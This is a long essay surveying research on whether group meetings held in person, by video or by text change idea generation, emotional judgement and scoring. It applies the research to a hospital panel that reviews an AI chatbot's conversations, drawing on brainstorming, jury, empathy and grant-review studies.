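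Macchi and De Pisapia (2024), in *Virtual reality, face-to-face, and 2D video conferencing differently impact fatigue, creativity, flow*, found almost no difference in the number of ideas groups produced. They studied 40 employees of an Italian electricity company, in ten groups that each met in person, by video and in virtual reality. In 20 minutes the groups averaged 16.2 ideas in person, 15.6 by video and 16.8 in virtual reality. Macchi and De Pisapia nevertheless describe in-person meetings as best for generating ideas. They point out that employees were more absorbed in person and offered more suggestions and explanations, and that recordings of the video calls often showed them using their phones.

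Ten groups are too few to show whether video changes the number of ideas. The figures are compatible with anything from about 28% fewer to 20% more, so they don't rule out the gap of about 15% among the engineers.

Some evidence also suggests that a single in-person session helps. In *An Experiment on Creativity in Virtual Teams* (Grund, Harbring and Klinkenberg, 2024), pairs did a similar task in two phases. There were 122 pairs, according to IZA, the research institute that published the paper. Pairs who worked in person did better than pairs who worked online, and pairs who met in person for at least one phase did better than those who never met in person.

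Groups probably come up with fewer ideas over video than in person. The best estimate of the difference comes from the engineers, because there were many of them and their task was close to their real work.

### Why talking groups produce fewer ideas

All these experiments use a group talking in one room as the standard of comparison, which is a low standard for listing ideas. In 1957 the advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal" groups, formed by combining the lists of the same number of people working alone and removing duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reviewed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference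 all used pairs.

Psychologists had proposed three causes. People in a group may try less hard because nobody can tell who contributed what. They may hold back ideas for fear of what others will think. Or they may lose ideas while they wait to speak, which is called production blocking. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate these causes.

Diehl and Stroebe first tested whether people produce fewer ideas in groups because they make less effort. Forty-eight schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, either in real groups of four or alone, with the ideas of four boys later pooled to form a "nominal" group. Half of the boys were told that their output would be assessed individually. This raised the average from 24 ideas to 32 in real groups, and from 65 to 84 in nominal groups. Effort therefore mattered, but individually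 assessed boys still produced far fewer ideas when they sat together. They also produced fewer good ideas, averaging 3 per real group and 13 per nominal group.

People working alone produced far fewer ideas when they feared evaluation. Students who expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for those who did not. If this fear explained why groups do badly, people in groups should already feel it, so an outside audience should affect them less than it affects people working alone. Diehl and Stroebe found no reliable sign of this, but they had only two groups in each condition and could easily have missed it.

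In the final experiment, the researchers put people in separate rooms. Each person had a panel of lights that showed when any of the other three was speaking. Some had to stay silent until all the lights were off, as if waiting their turn in a meeting, and others could ignore the lights. The topic was how to reduce unemployment.

| How four people worked | Had to wait for silence | Could hear the others | Average number of ideas |
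|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, with lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, with lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, with lights they could ignore | No | No | 103 |
| Separate rooms, without lights | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half, even when people did not hear the others. Fear of the group cannot explain this, because those people knew the group could not hear them. Each condition had only three groups, but the contrast between waiting and not waiting accounted for 96% of the variation between conditions.

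A shortage of speaking time does not seem to be the reason, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the groups that met in one room. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone holding an idea until a colleague finishes has little room to develop another. They expected letting people write down their ideas to help. In the chatbot review, a psychiatrist waiting to mention suicidal patients may think of nothing else while the engineer explains a memory fault.

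Waiting for a turn to speak reduces the number of ideas far more than meeting by video does. A panel that moves from video to a meeting room might produce 15% more ideas, while one that stops taking turns might produce twice as many. Pairs should gain less from ending turn-taking because they wait less. However, people may not notice that waiting reduces their output. Stroebe and Diehl later used the term "illusion of group effectivity" for the persistent belief that group discussion is a good way to generate ideas.

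### Typing at the same time

In text, people don't have to wait their turn, because everyone can type at once. In electronic brainstorming, people enter ideas on their own computers and can read the others' ideas when they are ready. Many systems also hide who wrote what, which should reduce the fear of evaluation.

Gallupe and colleagues (1992), in *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size*, had groups of students brainstorm once by talking and once by typing. In one experiment the groups had two, four or six members, and in the other six or twelve. In both experiments, the larger groups produced more unique ideas and more high-quality ideas when they typed, and were more satisfied than when they talked. The two methods differed less in the smaller groups. This fits production blocking, because when a group of twelve talks, each member has to wait for eleven other people. In a later meta-analysis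 by Darleen DeRosa, Carter Smith and Donald Hantula (2007), electronic groups also outperformed groups that met in person, including on idea quality.

A group that types its ideas together can outperform a talking group more easily than it can outperform the same people working alone. *Electronic Brainstorming: Illusions and Patterns of Productivity* concludes that small groups gain nothing from typing together and may do better as nominal groups, whose members work alone and then pool their ideas. Large groups do better typing together than either talking or working alone, probably because reading other people's ideas prompts new ones, and a large group supplies more ideas to read.

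The timing of the benefit supports this explanation. In *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming*, people who worked without seeing anyone else's ideas produced more ideas than electronic groups at the start of the session and fewer at the end. Other people's ideas seem to distract someone who still has plenty of their own, but help once they run out.

For a panel of five, this suggests that members should first write their lists alone, then read one another's lists and add to them. A hospital that wants suggestions from 30 staff could have them type into a shared document. Whether they are in the same building matters little for this purpose. Dennis and Wixom (2001), in *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis*, found that remote and in-person teams using such software produced equal numbers of ideas.

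A spoken meeting with a chat window differs from a meeting held only in text. The students on Microsoft Teams had a chat window and still produced the shortest lists, perhaps because they also had to talk through their ideas.

### Groups that list the harms of AI systems

In several recent experiments, people listed what could go wrong with an AI system. The experiments varied what people read or what help they received, but none compared one medium with another.

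Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten in-person workshops with 54 people. Six workshops considered a companion chatbot and four considered a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams had an AI assistant that could offer hints, group ideas and find reports of real incidents. For the chatbot, assisted teams listed 48% more benefits, risks and remedies in total than unassisted teams, but much of the difference came from benefits (68 compared with 29). Assisted teams listed 96 risks for the chatbot and unassisted teams listed 80. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42. With only two or three assisted workshops per system, and as many unassisted, such small differences in the number of risks could easily be due to chance.

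Raters found the chatbot risks listed by assisted teams more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. People tended to raise long-term and social risks, while the assistant mostly raised faults in the model. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models, so a newer one might help more. Teams might still be less critical of its suggestions when time is short, as one participant said their team was.

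The workshops also show how easily a review's design can cause production blocking. Govers and colleagues limited teams to seven people to avoid it, but the teams still discussed their ideas aloud while a coordinator added notes to a shared digital board. Some participants asked for software that would transcribe what everyone said. This would relieve the coordinator of note-taking, but people would still have to wait to speak.

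A list that people read beforehand can also affect how many risks they find. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, started with 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. They then generated a second list by having language models play people with a stake in the chatbot, such as parents, regulators and pharmacists, and pass risks to one another. Eleven teams of young chatbot users each received a sample from one of the two lists and worked out what each risk might lead to. Teams given the AI-generated risks found about 21 risks on average, compared with about 16 for teams given the practitioners' risks, and more of theirs concerned society or the way people relate to chatbots.

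The language models' output matched only 44% of the practitioners' risks, even when Zhou and colleagues included the simpler systems they had built for comparison. The experiment also had only eleven teams, so its result doesn't mean that a panel can leave listing possible failures to software.

Length is an incomplete measure of a list, since 20 risks that all concern privacy leave most of a system unexamined. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) therefore measured variety. The researchers sorted harms into 17 categories and calculated the Shannon entropy of each set of answers:

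H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of harms in a category, and the sum is over all categories. Entropy is zero if every harm falls into one category, and about 4.1 if the harms are spread evenly over all 17. Answers from people who read no story had an entropy of 2.3, as varied as an even spread over five categories. Nearly 80% of those answers concerned health, loss of a service or privacy. Entropy was 2.9 for people who read a story about the system, equivalent to about eight categories, and 3.7 for those who also had an interactive discussion, equivalent to 13. Only the group that had the discussion listed harms to culture or political life. Discussion may therefore help people list a wider range of harms, even if it is a slow way to produce a list.

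How far the brainstorming experiments apply to AI review depends on the mechanism. Production blocking comes from waiting to speak, so it should affect any list that a group compiles aloud. A narrowed gaze is less certain to affect AI review. Looking around a room may suggest a new use for a frisbee, but a pharmacist thinks of a dangerous drug interaction from professional knowledge. The engineers' results suggest that specialists also lose some ideas on video, but the engineers were inventing products, which rewards free association more than searching for faults does.

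### Choosing from the list

Video seems to do less harm when a group chooses among its ideas. In Brucks and Levav's laboratory experiment, video pairs were better than in-person pairs at picking their best idea, and among the engineers both kinds of pairs did equally well. The video pairs in the laboratory may have done better partly because their lists were shorter and so easier to choose from. Macchi and De Pisapia note that the advantage shrank when Brucks and Levav controlled for the number of ideas. The 54 student groups also chose about equally original ideas in person and by video.

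Dennis and Wixom's meta-analysis is less reassuring, since remote teams in their sample made worse decisions than in-person teams. It dates from 2001, before video calls were common, so its results may apply more to text than to video. These experiments mostly asked people to pick one favourite, whereas a review panel has to keep many possible failures on its list and decide which to test first. Choosing the first test well does not make up for dropping a lethal fault from the list.

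*Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people who select among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. A panel working in any medium could share this preference. It would then test for familiar failures and set aside strange ones, which the developer is less likely to have checked.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, the ranking rule affected which risks came out on top. When they gave priority to risks raised by the best-connected characters, familiar problems such as privacy leaks ranked highest. Favouring characters who linked otherwise separate groups raised the average novelty score from 3.18 to 3.48 out of 5. The simulated parent raised one of the risks that raters found most novel, that a child would rely on the chatbot and fail to develop friendships. A panel could similarly reserve some testing time for failures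 that only one member had listed.

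## Emotional judgements by juries and pairs meeting online

After a panel has listed possible failures and tested for them, it must also judge transcripts in which people are frightened or in despair. Suppose a woman tells the hospital chatbot at two in the morning that she has stopped taking her antidepressants and won't be needing the repeat prescription. The chatbot says it is sorry she is having a hard night, gives her a helpline number and explains how to cancel the prescription. The reviewers have to decide whether this reply was safe.

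The reviewers first have to judge how she feels. She may be recovering and glad to be off the tablets, or she may be planning to kill herself. A psychiatrist might see the cancelled order as a warning sign when the engineer does not.

The transcript may also move the reviewers. A nurse who once lost a patient to suicide may find it painful to read. That could make her blame the chatbot for more than it did, or help her notice a danger that a calmer reader would miss.

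A colleague's feelings may also sway panel members. If the patient representative's voice breaks while she describes such a night, members who had thought the AI's reply adequate may change their minds without learning anything new about it.

Whether the panel meets in person or online probably matters most for this last kind of influence. Reviewers know the woman only through her typed words, so meeting in person lets them see more of one another but no more of her. In court, by contrast, the person on the screen is often the one whose case is being decided. How courtroom research applies to a review panel therefore depends on whether the jurors saw one another or a witness on screen.

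### Juries that deliberated in person and online

*Virtually the same?* (2026), published in *Law and Human Behavior*, reports an experiment that varied only how jurors met to deliberate. The 317 participants, all members of the public, watched a videotaped trial about a car accident. They then deliberated in mock juries of about six people, with 24 juries meeting in person and 30 online.

Most outcomes did not differ significantly between the formats. The table shows the main exceptions. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

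| Outcome | Direction | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort that jurors reported | Higher online | 0.59 |
| Interruptions | More in person | 1.93 |
| Topics discussed | More in person | 0.59 to 1.02 |
| Jurors' age | Younger online | 0.55 |
| Jurors' wealth | Wealthier online | 0.66 |

In-person juries had far more interruptions than online juries. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average in-person jury had more interruptions than about 97% of the online juries. Brogdon (2022) similarly reports in *The Empathy Deficit in Pajama-Clad Online Jurors* that a juror in a real online trial in Dallas in 2021 remembered people waiting to check that nobody else was about to speak.

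Fewer interruptions could be good or bad for a panel, because some interruptions silence people and others come from a listener who has just understood a point and wants to add to it. The number of topics is easier to interpret. A panel that covers fewer topics might discuss the chatbot's sympathetic tone at length and never ask why it explained how to cancel the prescription. A chair who meets the panel by video can guard against this with a written list of questions about each transcript.

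Some of these differences may come from the jurors rather than the format. The researchers recruited both samples in the same way, but the online jurors were younger, wealthier and slightly better educated.

The experiment is a weak test of emotional judgement. Jurors deciding who was to blame for a car accident can spend most of their time on speeds, distances and right of way, even if the injuries were terrible. They don't have to work out whether someone's polite message conceals a wish to die. The researchers' hypotheses concerned attention, deliberation and diversity, not how strongly jurors would feel about anyone in the case. The meeting format might still matter when a reviewer is close to tears, even if it makes no difference to an argument about braking distances.

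### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

The finding that most outcomes did not differ is also less reassuring than it sounds. With 24 juries in one format and 30 in the other, the standard error of d is roughly

√(1/24 + 1/30) ≈ 0.27

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, so a difference below about 0.55 standard deviations would normally not be significant here. If deliberating online really made juries half a standard deviation less careful, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 43% of the time.

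The same problem affects verdicts. If half of the in-person juries found for the injured driver, the share among online juries would have to be about 27 percentage points higher or lower for the difference to be statistically significant. A hospital would want to know if moving its panel online changed one verdict in five, but an experiment with 54 juries could easily miss a change of that size.

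These calculations treat each jury as a single observation. Measures taken from individual jurors can be somewhat more precise because there are 317 jurors, but the six members of a jury are not independent observations, because they have just spent an hour arguing with each other.

To show that two formats are equivalent, researchers must decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out one that large. If they chose 0.3 standard deviations, they would need around 190 juries in each format for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the formats were identical. *Virtually the same?* therefore makes a very large effect on most of its outcomes unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate one.

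### Pairs who talked about their own feelings

*For better video meetings, try taking turns talking* (Bai, 2023) describes a Stanford experiment in which Stephanie Balters, Allan Reiss and colleagues put 72 people into pairs. Half of the pairs met in person and half over Zoom. Each pair chose the four most important safety rules for American highways and designed a way to save water in Californian homes. In a third task, which was explicitly about emotion, they told each other about times when their needs had not been met and how they had felt.

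Overall, the pairs worked about equally well in both formats, but on Zoom people spoke for longer before their partner replied or interrupted, which matches the later finding about juries. Pairs who switched speakers more often felt they had cooperated better, and the researchers who watched the recordings also rated their performance higher.

Balters describes the reduction in turn-taking on Zoom as bad for both the relationship and the work. But if Zoom pairs took fewer turns and still performed about as well as pairs who met in person, then either turn-taking has little effect on performance or something else about Zoom made up for the reduction. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since two people who are getting on well and making progress will naturally talk back and forth more. With 18 pairs in each format, the finding of equal performance is even less precise than the one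 from the juries.

The researchers also measured brain activity, using caps that shine near-infrared light into the head to track blood oxygen. They looked for coherence, meaning that activity in the two partners' brains rose and fell together. Among in-person pairs, coherence was highest while they shared their feelings. Zoom pairs showed more coherence during the highway and water tasks.

Balters warns against treating coherence as a sign of quality, because two people who are both straining to hear will also show similar activity in the parts of the brain that process sound. That makes it less certain that people connect emotionally in person and do their practical work well on video, as these results might suggest. Other laboratories have had mixed results. *Comparing design students’ inter-brain synchrony between face-to-face and online collaborations* cites one study in which video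 disrupted the usual pattern of coupling between partners in creative work. Others found that online partners could reach similar synchrony if they could see each other well enough, though it took more mental effort. The online jurors also reported more effort, so a remote panel may need shorter sessions or more breaks to do the same work.

After the three tasks, the researchers asked participants to spend two minutes telling their partner what they appreciated about them, such as a creative idea. Coherence increased in brain areas involved in social thinking, and pairs in both formats said afterwards that they felt more connected.

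The exercise is easy enough for any panel to try, but it came after the tasks, so it is not evidence that appreciation improves anyone's work. Participants might also have felt closer after two more minutes of friendly conversation about anything. Closeness does not always help a panel, either. A panel member whose colleague has just praised her judgement may find it harder to tell him that he has misread a suicidal patient.

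The emotion-sharing task also differs greatly from a review. The Stanford participants described their own feelings to someone who could ask questions, and they had no verdict to reach. People reviewing a chatbot's conduct have to agree on a verdict about a stranger, and they cannot ask her what she meant. The experiment is better evidence of how well reviewers might support one another after a difficult transcript than of how accurately they would judge it.

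### Empathy for a person on a screen

Some panels also hear from people affected by an AI system. The hospital's reviewers might interview the woman who wrote to the chatbot, or her family, and would have to decide whether to meet in person or by video. Lawyers have argued about much the same choice.

*Empathy and Remote Legal Proceedings* (Bandes and Feigenson, 2021) examines the fear that judges and jurors feel less empathy for people who appear on a screen. The fear came partly from studies of bail and immigration hearings before the pandemic. Brogdon cites two of the best-known findings, that judges in Cook County, Illinois, set higher bail for defendants who appeared by video and that immigration courts were more likely to order deportation after a video hearing.

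Bandes and Feigenson think there are plausible reasons for such an effect, and Brogdon lists eight from a draft of their article. A small image of a head and shoulders is less vivid than a person in the room, and viewers have fewer chances to mimic facial expressions without realising it, which is one way people come to feel what others feel. Mutual eye contact is impossible, and a grid of faces removes people from their surroundings. Viewers also get tired and blame the speaker for a poor connection. They do not experience the formality of a courtroom or see the person's family sitting behind them.

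The two professors' earlier article, *Virtual Trials* (2020), explains how some of these distortions work. A speaker's apparent size depends on how far they sit from the camera, and people judge a face more favourably when they see it from below than from above. When sound and picture are out of step, listeners have to work harder and may mistake their irritation for a dislike of the witness. The article also cites an experiment in which people who saw only someone's head felt less empathy, on some measures, than people who saw the upper body too. A panel can fix several of these problems by sending each witness a decent microphone and asking them to sit back from a camera at eye level.

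*Separable processes for live “in-person” and live “zoom-like” faces* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seeing a partner's face in person with seeing it at the same size on live video. In this Yale experiment, each of 14 pairs looked at each other across a table for three seconds at a time, both through a pane of glass and on monitors. People looked at the real face for longer, and their pupils were wider, a sign of arousal. Activity in some brain regions also matched more closely between partners when they saw each other in person.

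A person in the room therefore seems to hold attention better than the same person on a monitor. But the cameras were above the monitors, so the loss of eye contact might explain some of the difference. The participants were silent and kept their faces as neutral as they could, so they gave each other no feelings to identify. Greater arousal might help a reviewer understand a distressed witness, or it might only make the meeting feel more intense.

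Despite these mechanisms, Bandes and Feigenson conclude that there is no firm evidence that video in itself reduces empathy for people in legal proceedings. Brogdon, a trial lawyer who opposes forcing online juries on people in serious cases, cites the same mechanisms to argue that it probably does. They disagree about how much weight to give a plausible explanation for an effect that nobody has clearly shown.

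Bandes and Feigenson acknowledge several gaps in the evidence. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the few existing studies mostly cover bail and immigration hearings, where interpreters and poor sound or video may have affected the results. In many of these hearings only one person appeared by video, so the results may not apply to meetings where everyone is remote. Only two controlled studies had examined remote testimony, one with child witnesses and the other with people who said they had been sexually assaulted. Neither found a significant difference in empathy, but two studies, like 54 juries, may be too few to rule one out.

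In a later study, Hemrajani and colleagues found evidence that this inequality between participants matters. They analysed every case heard in three Pulaski County courthouses in 2020 and found that courts were less likely to dismiss charges in video hearings. They then examined how outcomes shifted when the technology changed, using other cases to account for trends that affected everyone. The disadvantage of video shrank when the litigants all used the same technology.

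These were real decisions, but the courts did not assign cases to video at random, and 2020 was an unusual year. The result is still a reason for a panel to avoid interviewing a hospital's lawyer in person and an injured patient by video. It may also be a reason to avoid meetings in which four reviewers sit together and a fifth joins by video, although the study was about the people being judged, not the people judging them.

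Bandes and Feigenson also think that video may increase empathy in some situations, and *Virtual Trials* contains some clues to how it could. Film directors use close-ups because audiences can identify an emotion more easily when a face fills the screen, and a juror at the far end of a courtroom never gets that view. A witness who testifies from home does not have to face a row of hostile spectators. Viewers can also still hear the person's story, which can generate empathy even without facial expressions.

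A mock-jury study described by JD Supra gives some support to the point about close-ups. Jurors said they could hear the accused more clearly, and see his face and gestures better, when he appeared on a screen. Their verdicts were most accurate, judged by the facts the researchers had written into the script, when he appeared on screen with his lawyer beside him. How a court presents someone on video may therefore matter as much as whether it uses video.

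More empathy would not always produce a better review, because people tend to feel more for those who resemble them. Bandes and Feigenson worry most that video will further disadvantage people who already receive less empathy because of their race, class or gender. *Virtual Trials* also notes that research overwhelmingly contradicts the common belief that a person's manner is a reliable guide to their honesty. A patient who describes an AI system's dangerous reply in a flat voice may have received the same reply as one who weeps, and the panel can usually check the log.

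### When a reviewer shows strong feelings

A panel that works only from transcripts avoids most of these problems, but its members still respond to one another. In *Seen but not Heard*, Phalen (2023) examined whether jurors who show emotion have more influence over the other jurors. The case resembles a chatbot review more than a car accident does. Mock jurors watched a video in which prosecutors accused a man of murdering his wife and the defence argued that she had killed herself. They then deliberated in groups of four to ten, at first in person and later, because of the pandemic, over Zoom.

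Afterwards, the jurors rated one another from 1 to 5 on how emotional each had been. They also rated each person's influence, persuasiveness and quality of argument, and Phalen averaged these three ratings into an influence score. The main analysis covered 708 jurors in 153 juries.

Phalen measured emotion in three ways, because what people feel, what they show and what others notice can differ. The jurors reported their own feelings and rated everyone else's, and software analysed the pitch and loudness of their voices. Of the 28 statistical models Phalen compared, those best supported by the data combined a juror's race with how emotional other jurors thought that juror was. Jurors whom others saw as more emotional had more influence.

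Jurors of every group had more influence when others saw them as emotional. The association was stronger for non-white jurors than for white ones, and about the same for women and men. Phalen had predicted that emotion would help white men and harm everyone else, because in earlier experiments men who expressed anger gained standing and women who did so lost it, and some studies found that Black people lost influence too.

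The findings might conflict because the studies used different kinds of emotion. The earlier experiments mostly used scripted emotion, so that a man and a woman could say identical words. Phalen studied emotion that arose naturally during deliberation, which may be more convincing. But scripted experiments are better at showing cause. In Phalen's juries, the same people rated a colleague's emotion and influence, so someone who made a strong impression may have scored highly on both. A person who talks a lot also has more chances to seem emotional and to persuade.

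Jurors who seemed more emotional had more influence in every demographic group, but women and non-white jurors had less influence overall. On a five-point scale, women's influence averaged 3.11 and men's 3.24, while non-white jurors averaged 3.03 and white jurors 3.21. These gaps are small, but they mean that a panel can include a patient representative and still give her views less weight.

Phalen also had to exclude 186 of the 1,138 jurors recruited because the software could not analyse their voices. These jurors had either said nothing or spoken without the recording picking them up. The study therefore covers only people who spoke audibly, and cannot show what happens to a reviewer who is too upset to speak. The analysis also put the 189 non-white jurors in a single category, although they came from several groups that may face quite different stereotypes.

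The voice analysis suggests that automatic monitoring of a panel's emotions can be unreliable. The software labelled 418 of the jurors, nearly 60%, as angry on average, but jurors' own ratings of how angry the evidence had made them averaged only 2.15 out of 5. The software was trained on recordings of actors and was right about 75% of the time when tested on more of those recordings. It may have mistaken loud speech for anger when jurors argued about a murder.

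Whether emotion persuades seems to depend partly on its target. Phalen cites a meta-analysis which found that anger about the subject of a message tends to persuade people, especially when the speaker also proposes a way to relieve it. Anger at a person is more likely to backfire. A nurse who is furious that the chatbot explained how to cancel a prescription, and who proposes that it first ask whether the patient is safe, will probably persuade more colleagues than one who is furious with the engineer.

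This does not show whether the nurse is right. Phalen's study measured influence by other jurors' ratings, and it used a murder trial in which either story could be true, so it could not check whether emotional jurors led their juries to better verdicts. A chair can reduce the risk without asking anyone to hide their feelings, by asking an upset reviewer which words in the transcript caused the reaction. If the reviewer can point to them, the others can examine the reason for themselves.

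The medium could matter because people can only respond to feelings they notice. Most video calls don't show a colleague's trembling hands, which would be visible across a table, and in a text discussion the others know only what the person chooses to write. Meeting by video or text might therefore keep a panel from being swayed by one member's distress, but it might also hide justified alarm. Phalen cites research in which women and people of colour had more trouble being heard on video calls and were interrupted more often there than in person. The much lower rate of interruptions among the online juries is compatible with this, because most of the interruptions in a jury could still be directed at the same person even if there were few of them.

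### Exposure to disturbing material

Some of Phalen's juries saw photographs that could have distorted their judgement before discussion began. Researchers randomly chose which participants saw the four colour photographs of the dead woman, three of them from her autopsy. Everyone heard a pathologist describe the same wounds, so the photographs added little information but could provoke strong emotion.

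Some participants also heard a special instruction from the judge explaining how the photographs might mislead them. Being upset can make people want to hold someone responsible, and they may then accept weaker proof. They may also pay more attention to evidence of guilt than to evidence of innocence.

Both risks apply to the review of a chatbot. If the panel learns that the woman died the next morning, the reviewers may want to blame the chatbot and may read a clumsy sentence as a cruel one. Her death makes the case more serious, but the quality of the reply depends on the information available to the chatbot when it answered. A panel could have its members assess the reply before they learn what happened to her, and give them a short warning like the judge's.

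The study excluded potential jurors who were unwilling to see gruesome photographs. This was an ethical safeguard, but it also kept the most sensitive people off the juries. A review panel can gradually lose such people too, if the members most troubled by the material resign.

Jurors see such photographs in a single trial, whereas someone who reviews chatbot conversations about self-harm may read hundreds of them. Repetition could make a reviewer so used to despair that they pass a reply that would once have alarmed them, or so sensitive that they see danger in ordinary sadness. If all the panel members read the same material for the same length of time, their standards may shift together, and their agreement would then stay high even as their verdicts changed.

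A panel can check whether its reviewers' standards have shifted by mixing old transcripts in with the new ones. Suppose a reviewer flagged 10 of 20 replies as unsafe in the first week and flags only 6 of the same 20 in the sixth. The reviewer's standard has probably changed, though the new one might be better, because people also learn with practice. Someone who has not been reading such material could score the same 20 replies, which would help the panel decide whether the reviewer has become more accurate or just harder to shock.

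## Grant review panels that moved from the meeting room to the telephone

Research funders have long run panels that work much as a hospital's AI review panel would. Experts read a dossier, score it alone, discuss it with colleagues and score it again. Some funders have moved these meetings from hotels to telephone or video, and their records show what happened when working experts, rather than students or mock jurors, stopped meeting in person.

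Unlike a chatbot, a grant application describes work that nobody has done yet, so a panel can't settle an argument by testing it. Grant panels also rank applications against one another for a limited budget, whereas a chatbot has to be safe enough even if it isn't competing with others. Grant panels are therefore a good guide to how experts arrive at a common score, but less useful for understanding how they would find a hidden fault.

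### Four years of panels at one institute

The American Institute of Biological Sciences runs review panels for other organisations. In 2011 it moved the panels for one federal research programme from hotels to the telephone and changed little else. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* (Gallo, Carpenter and Glisson, 2013) compared about 1,600 applications from the two years before the move and the two years after. Each panel had 7 to 12 experts. At least two of them wrote a critique of each application before the meeting, and after the discussion all members scored it from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst).

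| Year | Format | Applications | Average score | Average standard deviation of members' scores | Minutes per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | In person | 669 | 2.4 | 0.23 | 23 |
| 2010 | In person | 291 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 29 |
| 2011 | Telephone | 347 | 2.3 | 0.22 | 19 |
| 2012 | Telephone | 297 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |

Telephone panels gave slightly better scores than the in-person panels of 2010, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of 2009. Members' scores for the same application were as close together by telephone as in person. Inter-rater reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation, stayed between 0.84 and 0.87.

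The clearest difference was in time. The 2010 panels spent 7 to 10 minutes longer on each application than the telephone panels. The 2009 panels are a poorer comparison because they averaged 28 applications each, compared with 15 to 20 in later years. Two trial panels that met by video were quicker still, at 15 and 17 minutes per application, but they handled only 15 applications between them. Shepherd, Frampton and colleagues (2018), in *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, describe a similar gap at another American funder, where virtual panels took about 20 minutes per proposal and in-person panels 26. They caution that too little is known about the in-person meetings to be sure they were similar to the virtual ones.

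Gallo and colleagues suggest that people who have travelled to a hotel have nowhere else to be and tend to digress, while people on the telephone want to get back to their other work. We can't tell from the timings whether telephone panels cut digressions or useful scrutiny. Reviewers rated the fairness and thoroughness of discussion at 4.5 out of 5 both in 2008, when panels met in person, and in 2012.

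The main weakness of the comparison is that the panels judged different applications each year. If meeting by telephone had made panels confuse strong and weak applications much more often, the average score, the spread and the reliability could still have stayed the same, because panels could have given out the same mix of scores and their members could have agreed on them. The study is good evidence that telephone panels were about as generous as in-person panels and that their members agreed about as much, but it can't show whether the panels picked the right applications.

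### How far discussion moves a score

*A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* (Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) compared reviewers' scores before the meeting with their scores after discussion, for 260 applications reviewed in person and 212 reviewed by telephone. On average, discussion changed scores only a little, and slightly less by telephone than in person. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers were less engaged on the telephone. Longer discussions did not change scores much more than short ones, so the shorter telephone discussions probably don't explain the difference.

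Discussion changed outcomes no less often in the telephone panels, even though the shifts were smaller. Shepherd and colleagues report that discussion moved 10.0% of applications (about 26) across a hypothetical funding line in the in-person panels and 12.7% (about 27) in the telephone panels. A difference this small could easily be chance. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of 10% to 13% from earlier studies.

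These figures understate the importance of discussion, because most applications were never close to being funded. In the in-person panels, only 15.4% of applications, or about 40, had a fundable score after discussion. If half of the 26 applications that crossed the funding threshold moved above it, about a third of those 40 had a fundable score because of the discussion.

A Swiss study suggests that discussion matters most for middle-ranked applications. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) examined 134 applications, each of which two panel members had scored separately. The funder accepted the best and rejected the worst without debate, and its panels discussed the other 67 in person. The researchers worked out which applications would have won funding on the two members' scores alone, without a meeting. The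 outcome would have been the same for 73% of the 67 discussed applications. The panels funded about half of these, so a coin toss would have matched their decisions about 50% of the time.

A panel reviewing hundreds of chatbot transcripts could similarly save its meetings for those with middling scores. It should probably also discuss a random sample of the rest, because two reviewers can both pass a dangerous reply.

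Carpenter and colleagues found that when discussion changed an application's score, the new score was usually worse, both in person and by telephone. One explanation is that a single member who notices a flaw can point it out to everyone, while members have little to say when there are no flaws. This tendency would be useful on a safety panel, provided the flaws were real.

### Four panels with the same pile of applications

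Giving several panels the same applications helps show whether they pick the right ones. In *Studying the Study Section*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2016) recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and formed them into four panels, which reviewed cancer research applications from a common pool. Three panels met in person and the fourth met by video.

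The panels followed NIH procedure. Three assigned reviewers scored each application beforehand from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), and the panel discussed only the half with the best initial scores. After each discussion, the assigned reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members scored the application too. The panel's final score was the average of all members' final scores, multiplied by ten.

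The table combines results from this paper and *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017). Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if reviewers agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The agreement and score-change columns cover assigned reviewers only.

| Panel | Members | Minutes per application | Scores changed after discussion | Agreement before | Agreement after | Average final score |
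|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person 1 | 10 | 14.9 | 78% | 0.03 | 0.72 | 38.3 |
| In person 2 | 12 | 16.3 | 48% | 0.14 | 0.33 | 32.3 |
| In person 3 | 12 | 17.3 | 64% | 0.13 | 0.53 | 31.5 |
| Video | 8 | 13.9 | 45% | 0.07 | 0.63 | 31.6 |

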